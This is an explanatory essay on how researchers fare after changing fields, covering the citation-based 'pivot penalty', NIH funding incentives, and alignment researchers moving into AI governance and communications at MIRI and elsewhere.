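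Suppose there are only three journals. In the past, 80% of an author's citations went to the first journal, 20% to the second and none to the third. A new paper divides its citations equally between the second and third. The second is the only journal in common, so P · N is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The lengths of P and N are √0.68, or about 0.82, and √0.5, or about 0.71. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.17 and the pivot size about 0.83. If the new paper had divided its citations equally between the first two journals, the pivot size would have been about 0.14.

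A score of 0.83 is less extreme than it looks, because the median in 2020 was 0.60 for ordinary papers and 0.82 for papers on COVID-19, which drew in scientists from every field. The scores also depend on how finely one divides knowledge. When Hill and colleagues used 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals, only 5% of papers scored above 0.5. Pivot size is useful for ranking moves, but it doesn't measure the share of their knowledge that researchers will lose.

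The measure would work poorly for alignment researchers without some changes. It requires at least five works by each author and at least five references in each paper, but many people in the field are too junior or write mainly on internet forums. The database also treats a series of preprints (papers released before peer review) as a single venue, so two alignment papers that mostly cite preprints could look close even if one is about logic and the other about language models.

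### The size of the penalty

The published study covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. A paper counts as a hit if it is in the top 5% for citations in its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%. The hit rate was 7.4% for the papers closest to their authors' earlier work and 2.2% for those furthest from it. Hill and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives equivalent figures of 8.0% and 3.8% for patents.

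Some of this gap could come from differences between people, since scientists who often change topic may be less successful whatever they work on. To allow for this, Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. The closest papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the furthest were 1.8 points less likely, a gap of 3.9 points compared with 5.2 in the raw data. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* gives the two figures as 2.1% and 1.8%, which would make the difference look trivial, but the preprint gives them as percentage points, which are large relative to an average hit rate of 5%.

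The citation penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 fields, and in 88% of them it grew steeper over the five decades. High-pivot preprints were also less likely to be published. Inventors were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers in a patent than the lowest-pivot ones. The highest-pivot patents were worth 29% less than the lowest-pivot ones, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued.

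Hill and colleagues found that high-pivot work was even rarer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% of papers by citations, which gives no sign that outsiders offset their more frequent failures with more than their share of great breakthroughs. A displaced researcher therefore can't count on an outsider's perspective to make up for lost expertise.

### When earlier findings turn out to be unreliable

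Most of the pivots in these data were voluntary or happened for unknown reasons. The closest parallel to a wind-down is what Hill and colleagues call a "push" event. When a journal retracts a paper because its results are wrong or unreliable, scientists who were building on it may have to change course.

The study used about 13,500 retracted papers and 146,744 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. Hill and colleagues compared these researchers with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year, matched by how much they had published beforehand. They followed both groups from four years before the retraction to four years after.

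| Change relative to the comparison group | Pivot size | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All who had cited the retracted paper | +0.025 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Those who had cited it more than once (16,413) | +0.037 | −0.7 percentage points |

If the researchers' average hit rate was 5%, a fall of 0.7 points means they lost about one hit in seven. The larger pivots and the lower hit rates both began in the year of the retraction, which makes it more likely that the retraction caused them. A smaller test gave similar results using a 2015 project that tried to repeat 100 psychology studies and failed with 64 of them.

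It is less certain that moving lowered these researchers' impact. Over almost the whole range of pivot sizes, the hit rate in the raw data falls by 5.2 points. At that rate, an extra 0.037 of pivot should lower the hit rate by about 0.2 points, but it fell by 0.7 points for the researchers who had relied most on a retracted paper. Forced moves may reduce impact more than chosen ones, or the retraction may have done harm in other ways, for instance by spoiling half-finished projects that depended on the bad result. The second possibility makes it hard to accept a regression by Hill and colleagues that attributes the whole fall in impact to the pivot.

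Either explanation is relevant to a wind-down. A scientist who had cited a retracted paper normally kept their job, their colleagues and most of their research programme, so someone who loses a whole agenda will probably have to move further and lose more. But an agenda can be wound down without its earlier results being false. MIRI's leaders gave up on their 2017 research because it was moving too slowly, and some of what the researchers learned may still have been correct.

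During the pandemic, researchers moved to an urgent subject, COVID-19. Hill and colleagues judged papers from 2020 by the past hit rate of the journals that accepted them, because citations take time to build up. COVID-19 papers generally appeared in better journals than other papers, but this advantage shrank as the pivot grew. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse on average than papers on other subjects with a median or smaller pivot. A researcher who moves into an area in high demand may likewise lose the benefit if the area is far enough from their previous work.

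### Unfamiliar readers or missing expertise

A newcomer's work might have little impact because readers don't know the newcomer, or because the work is weaker. To separate these explanations, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal at around the same time, which should have roughly the same readers. The penalty was about 28% less steep in this comparison, so most of it remained even with similar readers. A journal that covers many subjects has several audiences, so this test may somewhat underestimate the role of reputation.

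The results for patents support the same conclusion. The penalty for changing direction also appears in the decisions of inventors looking for useful science and investors valuing companies, who have little reason to care whether a scientist is well known in a particular academic community.

High-pivot papers are more likely than others to cite combinations of sources that rarely appear together, but they make less use of the standard combinations that most successful papers in a field build on. This suggests that newcomers have original ideas but not enough grounding in the field's existing knowledge. That fits the skill-weights model, in which people lose value when they move to work that needs a different mix of skills.

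An experienced colleague might supply the missing knowledge. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did produce higher-impact work on average, but even in those teams, impact fell as the pivot grew. A person who makes a long move with a good new co-author may still do better than one who makes the same move alone, though both would have done better with a shorter move. The data aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the co-author, since stronger researchers may also find it easier to attract collaborators.

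Career stage made little difference to the penalty. It was slightly steeper for senior researchers, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose, but it was already strong at the very start of a career. But senior researchers did not avoid large moves during the pandemic. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, which describes an earlier version of the research, notes that the scientists most likely to take up COVID-19 work were highly productive and later in their careers.

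Grants mostly supported small pivots, and the penalty appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant. This is weak evidence about whether money helps researchers change direction. A grant for a specific project usually pays for work the applicant already knows how to do, and the data don't identify grants that gave people time to learn a new subject.

### Criticisms of the study

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an expert review commissioned and published by The Unjournal, the reviewer praised the study's data and wide scope but thought it had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the results, and questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field.

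The last of these criticisms is the easiest to answer, because Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with fields and still found a penalty. Changes in journals' preferences could affect which papers get published, but they can't easily explain why investors value high-pivot patents less. The concern about timing is more serious. Hill and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted citations over different periods, so the penalty isn't simply due to readers taking longer to notice a newcomer's paper. But the rewards of a move may come in later papers, after the researcher has learned the new subject, and the study did not follow people long enough to test this.

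This gap matters because the measure compares each paper with the author's work from the past three years. In the example above, the author's first paper in the new area had a pivot of 0.83. Once half of the author's citations from the past three years come from papers like that one, another such paper has a pivot of only about 0.28. After three years entirely in the new area, the old work drops out of the calculation and the pivot is zero. The penalty therefore applies to the first works after a move and is not direct evidence about the rest of a career. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction seems costly "at least initially".

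An opinion piece in Undark (2025) called the penalty anti-intellectual and blamed the incentive structure in science. Better incentives might make employers and journals more patient with newcomers, but they would do less about the part of the penalty that comes from not knowing the subject.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The pivot penalty concerns scientists who have already changed direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction in the first place, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also runs competitions for research on topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each competition in the study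 set aside roughly $2–3 million.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) explains for a general audience how Myers estimated scientists' reluctance to change direction. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the aims of each funding competition and looked at who applied. Scientists who pass up a large amount of funding for an unfamiliar topic but compete for a smaller amount close to their own work show how much they dislike changing direction. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, a common size of change in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large.

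An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a scientist needed four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to change direction by one standard deviation, which the abstract described as a qualitatively small difference. Familiarity with the topic mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to a competition's topic affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

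Changes in research direction that the NIH paid for did not last. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

The dollar figures don't carry over to alignment. Running a biomedical laboratory is expensive, and $4 million is more than half of what MIRI expected to spend on everything in 2020. The scientists in the study could also turn the money down and carry on with their own research. Someone whose agenda has just lost its funding can't do that, so a much smaller sum might persuade them to move. But the finding that extra money attracts few people to a subject far from their own probably does apply to alignment. A funder who offers generous grants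 for evaluations should expect applications mainly from people who already do something similar.

Despite these results, paying scientists to change direction may be worthwhile. In the published paper, Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for it. In the 2018 version, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

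Gautheron (2023) also inferred learning costs from how scientists changed topics, and found that these costs shape how they redistribute their effort. Scientists with more diverse social capital (broadly, the resources available through their professional relationships) changed their research more. Social capital also mattered more for moves between distant subjects. This is a correlation, and people who like variety may simply collect more varied contacts. Still, it gives researchers on a struggling agenda some reason to get to know people who work on other things before their funding ends.

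### Does the penalty mean that researchers should stay?

Someone could use these findings to argue that when an agenda's funding ends, researchers who want to be useful should look for a new funder rather than leave. Work far from what a person knows has less impact on average, and leaving usually means doing such work.

The argument depends on the old agenda still being a reasonably good place to work. For a researcher with an average hit rate of 5%, the comparison within researchers implies a hit rate of about 7.1% for their closest work and 3.2% for their furthest, so even a researcher who makes the longest move keeps about 45% of the chance of a hit. A researcher should move if staying is likely to produce less than 45% of what someone already established in the new agenda could achieve, even if the penalty never fades. With the raw figures of 7.4% and 2.2%, the threshold is 30%. Soares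 gave no number for MIRI's 2017 research, but he called the project largely a failure, so he presumably thought more work on it would be worth well under half as much as work on a promising alternative.

If the penalty for moving fades, the old agenda has to be more valuable to justify staying. Suppose a mover works at 45% of full value for three years and at full value afterwards. The three years are a guess, since nobody has measured the recovery. Over five years, the mover produces the equivalent of 3.35 years of full-value work, so moving is better unless the old agenda is at least 67% as valuable as the new one. Over ten years, the figure is about 84%. A researcher who expects the important decisions about AI to come soon has less time to recover from a move, and so has more reason to stay with a mediocre agenda.

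In the retraction results, the researchers who had to move did worse than those whose sources had held up. This isn't evidence for staying, because testing whether moving was a mistake would require comparing those who moved with those who kept building on the discredited paper. There is no reason to think the second group did better.

Citations are also a poor measure of usefulness to AI safety. A test for dangerous capabilities that one company uses before each release could prevent serious harm but rarely be cited. A heavily cited paper might do more to make AI systems powerful than to make them safe. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so that work could earn few citations however good it was.

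The penalty could still matter for alignment researchers. If newcomers do weaker work because they don't know the subject, their work will probably also be less useful for safety. The penalty may be milder in alignment, which has less established knowledge to catch up on than, say, biochemistry. Hill and colleagues think growing specialisation helps explain why the penalty has steepened over time, which fits this guess, but nobody has tested whether the penalty is milder in alignment.

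The evidence suggests that redeployed researchers will start slowly, so an employer who judges them on their first paper or first six months is likely to undervalue them. Wang told Physics World that institutions should provide funding or protected time to explore new ideas, or pair people who change fields with established researchers. He advised researchers to base new work on the conventions of either their old field or the new one. For someone leaving agent foundations, that could mean starting with a theoretical question about how trained neural networks behave before taking on large experiments.

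When two agendas look equally promising, the one closer to a researcher's previous work is the better choice. Agendas are rarely equally promising, though, and a somewhat better one can justify a bigger change of direction, particularly for someone with many working years ahead.

Hill and colleagues suggest that organisations entering a new area should consider hiring people who already know it instead of expecting existing staff to adapt. This is sensible advice for a director with an urgent vacancy, but it leaves the displaced researcher without a job, and alignment organisations often can't find enough experienced people to hire. Hill and colleagues also advise funders to support a varied set of scientists before their expertise is needed, because moving people later is slow. A funder who did this would keep several alignment agendas going at once, so that when one ended, the others would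 already have people able to teach the newcomers.

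## Moving from alignment research into governance and communications

Some researchers whose agenda is wound down leave technical alignment work but keep trying to reduce the risks from AI. They can go into technical governance, public communication or policy work (advising and trying to persuade the people in government who write the rules for AI). One person at a small organisation may do all three, but the jobs need different skills.

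### A typical task in each kind of work

Someone in technical governance might assess a draft standard for how companies should test their models. For example, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate AI systems, drafted guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. MIRI's governance team replied that the guidance should stress the uncertainty in evaluations of what a model can do and use less optimistic language (MIRI, *Technical Governance Team*).

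Suppose a standard requires a company to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gives no useful help in the test. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, allowed too few attempts or left out tools that a determined user would add. Someone assessing the standard has to notice that it treats these cases alike and propose a test that would distinguish them. This is ordinary criticism of an experiment, which people from most alignment agendas have practised.

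Other parts of commenting on an agency's proposals are less familiar to researchers. The agency sets the deadline and can't use even a good comment that arrives a month late. It needs suggested wording more than a general objection, and it can adopt only changes within its powers. The tasks in MIRI's job advert *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* include reporting on the limitations of AI policies and designing better ones. Applicants need a strong background in AI safety and some familiarity with a relevant area such as AI chips or policy, though a strong generalist also qualifies, and they should be comfortable learning on the job. MIRI listed project management first among the manager's possible duties because it needed that most, including keeping work on schedule and judging whether projects should continue.

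A typical task in policy work is briefing a legislator's staff. If an aide asks whether a US senator should support a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to Congress, a researcher can explain which incidents matter, which of them a company would notice, and which might stay hidden. Practice at stating uncertainty also helps. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI risk in December 2023 by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*).

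The aide also needs to know whether the law could pass, which most researchers have never had to think about. A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks incident reporting might have that much support, while a strong general AI law would struggle to get it. A proposal can also be added as an amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. A researcher who doesn't know this may spend the meeting arguing for a law the office can't deliver instead of suggesting a workable amendment.

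Contacts also matter, because busy officials tend to listen to people their colleagues already trust. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, sits on a committee on AI and nuclear command systems with two retired US Air Force generals, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee*. Researchers don't gain contacts like these through a good publication record. US law restricts how much a charity can lobby, so MIRI works with organisations that are freer to campaign.

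*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, is a good example of public communication. It is a half-hour introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. Several of its writers worked in communications at MIRI, and Soares and Yudkowsky were co-authors. It divides the case into five claims, the first of which is that AI progress won't stop at human ability. It supports this claim with the example of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the worst professional players to never losing to the best.

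Theorists already know how to break an argument into claims and anticipate objections. Choosing an example such as Go is harder, because the writer has to know what a newcomer will find surprising and what they will accept without proof. Researchers also have to learn to leave things out. MIRI, for example, offers a two-page summary for readers who won't spend half an hour on the subject.

MIRI advises people who want to help to favor communication that reaches many people at once. A podcast with a few hundred listeners may be a better use of time than a private conversation. In policy work, however, one private conversation with the right aide can be worth more than the podcast. Someone who writes well but dislikes meetings might therefore do well in communications and badly in policy, even though employers and news reports often group the two.

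### MIRI's new strategy in 2024

MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and it turned to alignment around 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking, took up agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 began pursuing engineering directions that did not succeed. MIRI wanted to tie its identity to as little as possible beyond its mission, so that it could drop any strategy that turned out to be wrong.

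After the 2020 wind-down, the organisation's leaders spent about two years looking for a better plan. They kept supporting agent foundations and the 2017 programmes on a smaller scale, and wrote up why they thought the world was badly prepared. They didn't find a technical plan they wanted to put their main effort into.

Two changes of mind then led to the new strategy, the first about technical work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, but that included one answer of 52, and the majority expected AGI in under ten.

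MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. In early 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended Schumer's forum and found senators and their staff taking notes. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, but more likely to than any other plan.

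MIRI's new strategy put policy first, communications second and research last. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If that wasn't possible yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Communications would support the policy work, and research would include both alignment and studies that helped with policy. In May, communications manager Gretta Duleba wrote more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that the aim was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

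Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She supported a short-term push on policy and communications but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. She wanted more empirical staff and more technical work on safety standards, and suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. She also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from large regulatory victories within one to three years.

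Thiergart then founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024, which let her do some of what she had argued for. Her full proposal would have had a place for more of MIRI's existing researchers, because a theorist could contribute to a framework for safety standards without learning to write for the public.

### Who changed role and who was new

Two versions of MIRI's staff page allow a rough count. *Our Team* shows the staff before the Agent Foundations team left in mid-2024 to continue independently, and *Team* shows the staff in May 2026. The table leaves out the five leaders, who were the same people in both.

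| Post in May 2026 | People | Similar post at MIRI before | Moved from alignment research at MIRI | Not on the earlier page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Communications | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Other research | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Data science and operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **21** | **3** | **1** | **17** |

Of the 14 people in governance and communications at MIRI, only Peter Barnett is known to have moved from alignment research there. Rob Bensinger had worked in communications at MIRI since 2013, and the other 12 appear to be new hires. MIRI's earlier list of researchers, which it called incomplete, named six people and omitted Barnett. In 2026, two of the six still did research at MIRI, four were no longer listed, and none worked in governance or communications there. Because the earlier list was incomplete, the count could miss a researcher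 who changed role and left before 2026.

The new staff had varied backgrounds. David Abecassis was the lead designer of Teamfight Tactics, a strategy video game, before he studied competition between the US and China through MATS, with Thiergart as his mentor. Aaron Scher, who has a psychology degree, had done independent alignment research and managed teams working on interpretability and sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. He moved from alignment to governance, but came from outside MIRI. Harlan Stewart had taught mathematics and programming and done research at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Joe Rogero was a reliability engineer with technical writing experience, according to MIRI's *Joe Rogero*. Duleba had managed large engineering teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor.

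MIRI therefore changed its work mainly by hiring. The best-known researchers it redeployed were two of its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares handed the job of chief executive to Bourgon, became president and wrote essays for a wider audience. Yudkowsky followed the TIME article with a TED talk, and both gave many podcast interviews. In September 2025 they published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither was new to this kind of work, and Yudkowsky had been writing popular introductions to rationality for years, so their success with the public is weak evidence that a typical mathematician could do the same.

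Barnett is a more useful example. He has a master's degree in physics and has published research in quantum optics. He moved into governance from the small group of 2022–23. In early 2024 he and Jeremy Gillen, another member of the group, wrote a report arguing that catastrophe was the default result of training powerful AI without fundamental advances. By April he and Thiergart were the only members of the new governance team.

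The team hoped to have five to eight people by the end of 2024. That year it sent comments to US agencies on AI risk management and on reporting rules for companies with advanced models and large computing clusters. It also commented on a framework by four US senators, according to MIRI's newsletter. By May 2025 the team had published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Scher concentrated on verification, or ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement about AI.

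In May 2026 MIRI's governance team had four researchers, one fewer than the minimum it had aimed for in 2024. Thiergart had left, and MIRI was looking for a manager. Even so, the team had become central to MIRI, which described its 2026 efforts as largely split between technical governance research and communications. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI told donors that their money had once funded alignment papers and now funded the governance team's work and the book.

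A member of MIRI's communications team wrote that making this change was a large part of why MIRI looked quieter from outside in 2024 than in 2023. This resembles the slow start that the pivot penalty would predict for an individual, but MIRI was also hiring a new team, so some of the delay would have happened even with experienced staff. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the change, since MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024.

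### Paul Christiano and Miles Brundage

Paul Christiano moved from technical alignment research into government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

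His government work included evaluating the most advanced models, so he could use his technical knowledge directly. He had also written about AI regulation and companies' safety policies the autumn before his appointment. His work therefore changed less than the new employer suggests. He could also have stayed in his previous job, because nobody had wound down his agenda.

Christiano held the government post until 2026 and still advises CAISI, but his main job is again leading the Alignment Research Center, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable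 level. He will keep advising the government but take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in model evaluations, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

Miles Brundage made a much smaller change, because he already worked on policy questions as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. He needed few new skills when he left in 2024 for independent policy work, though he gave up an employee's access in exchange for more freedom to publish. By April 2026 he was a strategy adviser to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, according to its *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. Advisory posts are often part-time, so this is probably not his main occupation.

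Brundage hardly changed his kind of work, and Christiano entered government with a reputation that let him start near the top, though news reports might describe both men as safety researchers who went into policy. A theorist with a few years' experience should expect something closer to Barnett's path, with a junior role in a team that values their technical background and has someone who can teach them the rest.

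### The case for moving researchers into policy

The usual argument for this move depends on four claims: technical work will not be ready in time, policy can provide more time, too few technical people work in policy, and alignment researchers can learn the work. Each claim has drawn serious objections, several of them in the comments on MIRI's announcement.

MIRI's leaders were confident that alignment research would be too slow. One commenter replied that only about ten to twenty people had tried to develop original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail too. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped the idea. On this view, alignment needs more people with unusual ideas, and a general move into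 policy would leave it with fewer.

Soares's own position doesn't fully support leaving technical work either. He has written that alignment is probably about as hard as other scientific fields that people have mastered, and his main worry is that hardly anyone works on the hard parts. That could be a reason to move displaced researchers to those parts. It supports moving them into policy only if he is also right that most people won't recognise the hard parts until it is too late.

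Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought MIRI was risking its credibility by relying so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. If the field made progress, or seemed to, people might stop listening to MIRI's other reasons for slowing down. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed that the group should lose credibility if it proved wrong. He was comfortable relying on the claim, and said that without it he would be much less keen on government intervention. A researcher who doubts the claim therefore shouldn't adopt MIRI's conclusion just because MIRI is well informed.

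A researcher can decide without certainty, by comparing what they could add to a technical agenda with what they could add in policy. Someone whose agenda has just ended may have little to add to technical work for a year or two. People who agree about the urgency can still sensibly choose different work. Christiano, for example, now thinks that AI could escape human control in the very near term, but his main job is theoretical work meant as a backup in case today's alignment methods fail.

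The claim that policy can gain time is at least as doubtful. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, don't expect a treaty between the US and China. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China had slowed down. Without verification, each country would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

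The brothers still see a use for policy work. They expect a deadly AI accident to bring the two presidents to direct talks, and they want the US to have the tools to enforce a deal ready by then. MIRI argued similarly in 2024 that groundwork could prove useful after a disaster that made politicians more alarmed. The missing verification technology is also something technical governance researchers can work on, so this objection gives some alignment researchers a reason to move into governance.

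Public opinion is less of an obstacle than it was. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Wiblin says that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But the main reason to listen to Coxon was that he was giving up a job at a leading company, and a theorist who joins a communications team can't repeat that. Nobody can tell how far earlier work by groups such as MIRI had prepared the audience.

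A researcher can support safety rules without supporting a long halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour more government expertise and faster development of verification, but they aren't certain that deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments might regulate badly. A researcher who shares that doubt could still work on verification, since it keeps an agreement to slow AI possible and doesn't require the researcher to decide whether there should be one.

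The claim that policy lacks technical people has better support. Thiergart thought that strong technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers were badly missing, and Fist and colleagues list the government's limited ability to understand automated AI research as a problem to fix. But a shortage of researchers may not be what holds an agency back, since another expert can do little if nobody has the authority to act on the expert's findings. Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. In November the agency was still tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

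Outside government, MIRI's team can publish criticism of a federal standard without anybody's approval, though officials can ignore it. MIRI's hiring also raises doubt about how much alignment experience helps. If a game designer can become a technical governance researcher with some training, policy organisations may need people who learn quickly more than people with ten years of alignment theory. That would make it easier for a displaced researcher to qualify but reduce their advantage over other applicants.

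It is unclear whether alignment researchers can learn governance and communications work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of MIRI's announcement, who strongly supported the new strategy, pointed out that MIRI may have recruited its staff for technical knowledge, general rationality and optimism about solving alignment, and that policy and outreach might need quite different skills. Someone who joined because they believed alignment was solvable might also find it hard to spend their days telling people that nobody will solve it in time.

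One reader asked how posts on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI published many of its main views, would persuade decision-makers. Another replied that journals are far slower and that posts often reach officials indirectly. A third saw both good and bad in this, because no one with relevant expertise has to check a forum post. Researchers who have mostly written for one another may underestimate how much their publishing habits have to change.

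The best evidence that this work can be learned comes from people who have made the change. Barnett made it within one organisation. The Harris brothers trained as physicists, ran a start-up and built relationships with senior officials without a background in national security. A commenter who disliked the tone of Yudkowsky's TIME article thought Bourgon had explained the arguments so well on a Politico podcast that MIRI might manage the shift after all. These examples can't show how often people fail, because a researcher who tried policy for a year and gave up would be much harder to find.

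MIRI's hiring suggests that the commenter's worry was reasonable. It hired new people for most of the posts, and most of the researchers on its earlier list left or continued with research. Those researchers may not have wanted to move, or MIRI may have thought others would do the work better. In either case, the four claims, if true, would show that policy needs people, but not that a particular researcher should move. Someone with a good option in technical work might do more good there.

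One critic feared the worst combination, in which MIRI failed to influence politics but discouraged people from technical research. This objection applies more to how an organisation talks about its move than to the move itself. Moving a few people into governance deprives the field only of their technical work, but telling everyone that technical work is hopeless could drive away more researchers than MIRI has ever employed.

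### Going back after two or three years

A researcher who isn't sure about these claims might try governance for a while and return if it goes badly. Christiano, the clearest documented case, spent about two years in government and then went back to leading theoretical alignment research. But he had founded the organisation he returned to and didn't need recent papers to get the job. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's 2026 lectures, noted that Christiano had published little in recent years. A junior researcher with the same gap would find it harder to convince an employer.

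Thiergart partly returned to technical work. Before MIRI she had done experimental research on steering models through their internal activity. After two years at MIRI she left to lead a task force on protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart*. Her team has written a security standard and is building prototype data centres with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. This work is closer to engineering than commenting on draft regulations is, but it differs from her earlier research.

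No large study has followed alignment researchers into governance and back, but Hill and colleagues' measure of pivot size, which uses a three-year window, suggests why the length of the absence might matter. If a researcher publishes at a steady rate and their governance papers cite none of the journals that their alignment papers cited, their first alignment paper after returning has a pivot of about 0.11 after one year away, about 0.55 after two years, and 1 after three.

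These numbers overstate what the researcher has lost, because people still remember a subject after it drops out of a three-year window. They also leave out any overlap between the two kinds of work. Someone like Barnett, who studies the limits of evaluations, will keep reading technical papers and could return to experimental work with a much smaller pivot. A person who has spent three years meeting legislators' staff or writing for the public will usually need a larger one.

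Researchers who leave technical work and later return will find that the field has changed. An interpretability researcher who left for policy in 2023, when sparse autoencoders looked promising, would have returned in 2026 to find Google DeepMind's team using simpler tools for different problems. Theorists are at less risk of falling behind, since a proof doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model, but they may find even fewer jobs in theory than when they left.

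Researchers who take government posts also risk having less to show a future employer if their agency stops publishing, and a change of leadership may end their project early. A researcher who might want to return to research should ask what they will be allowed to publish before accepting such a post. Writing an occasional paper with former colleagues would also help keep their technical knowledge current and give at least one possible employer recent experience of working with them.

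## Specialist knowledge that is lost when a team disperses

People who work on the same problems for years build up knowledge that none of them holds alone. When they disperse, the field can lose their tacit knowledge, shared vocabulary, memory of failed attempts and ability to train newcomers. A skill-weights calculation doesn't capture this knowledge because it scores one person at a time. A researcher who returns from governance after three years can catch up on the papers they missed, but may find it harder to find the old team if its members have taken other jobs.

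### What writing can preserve

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together but have not written down. In theoretical research, much of it is judgement about what to try. Anyone with the right training can check a published proof, but doing so won't teach them how to find a theorem worth proving. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory, argued in its announcement that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that people acquire such judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. Resolution had a reason to stress this because it wanted to bring theorists together in one large organisation, but the employers whom MATS interviewed also found research taste hard to get.

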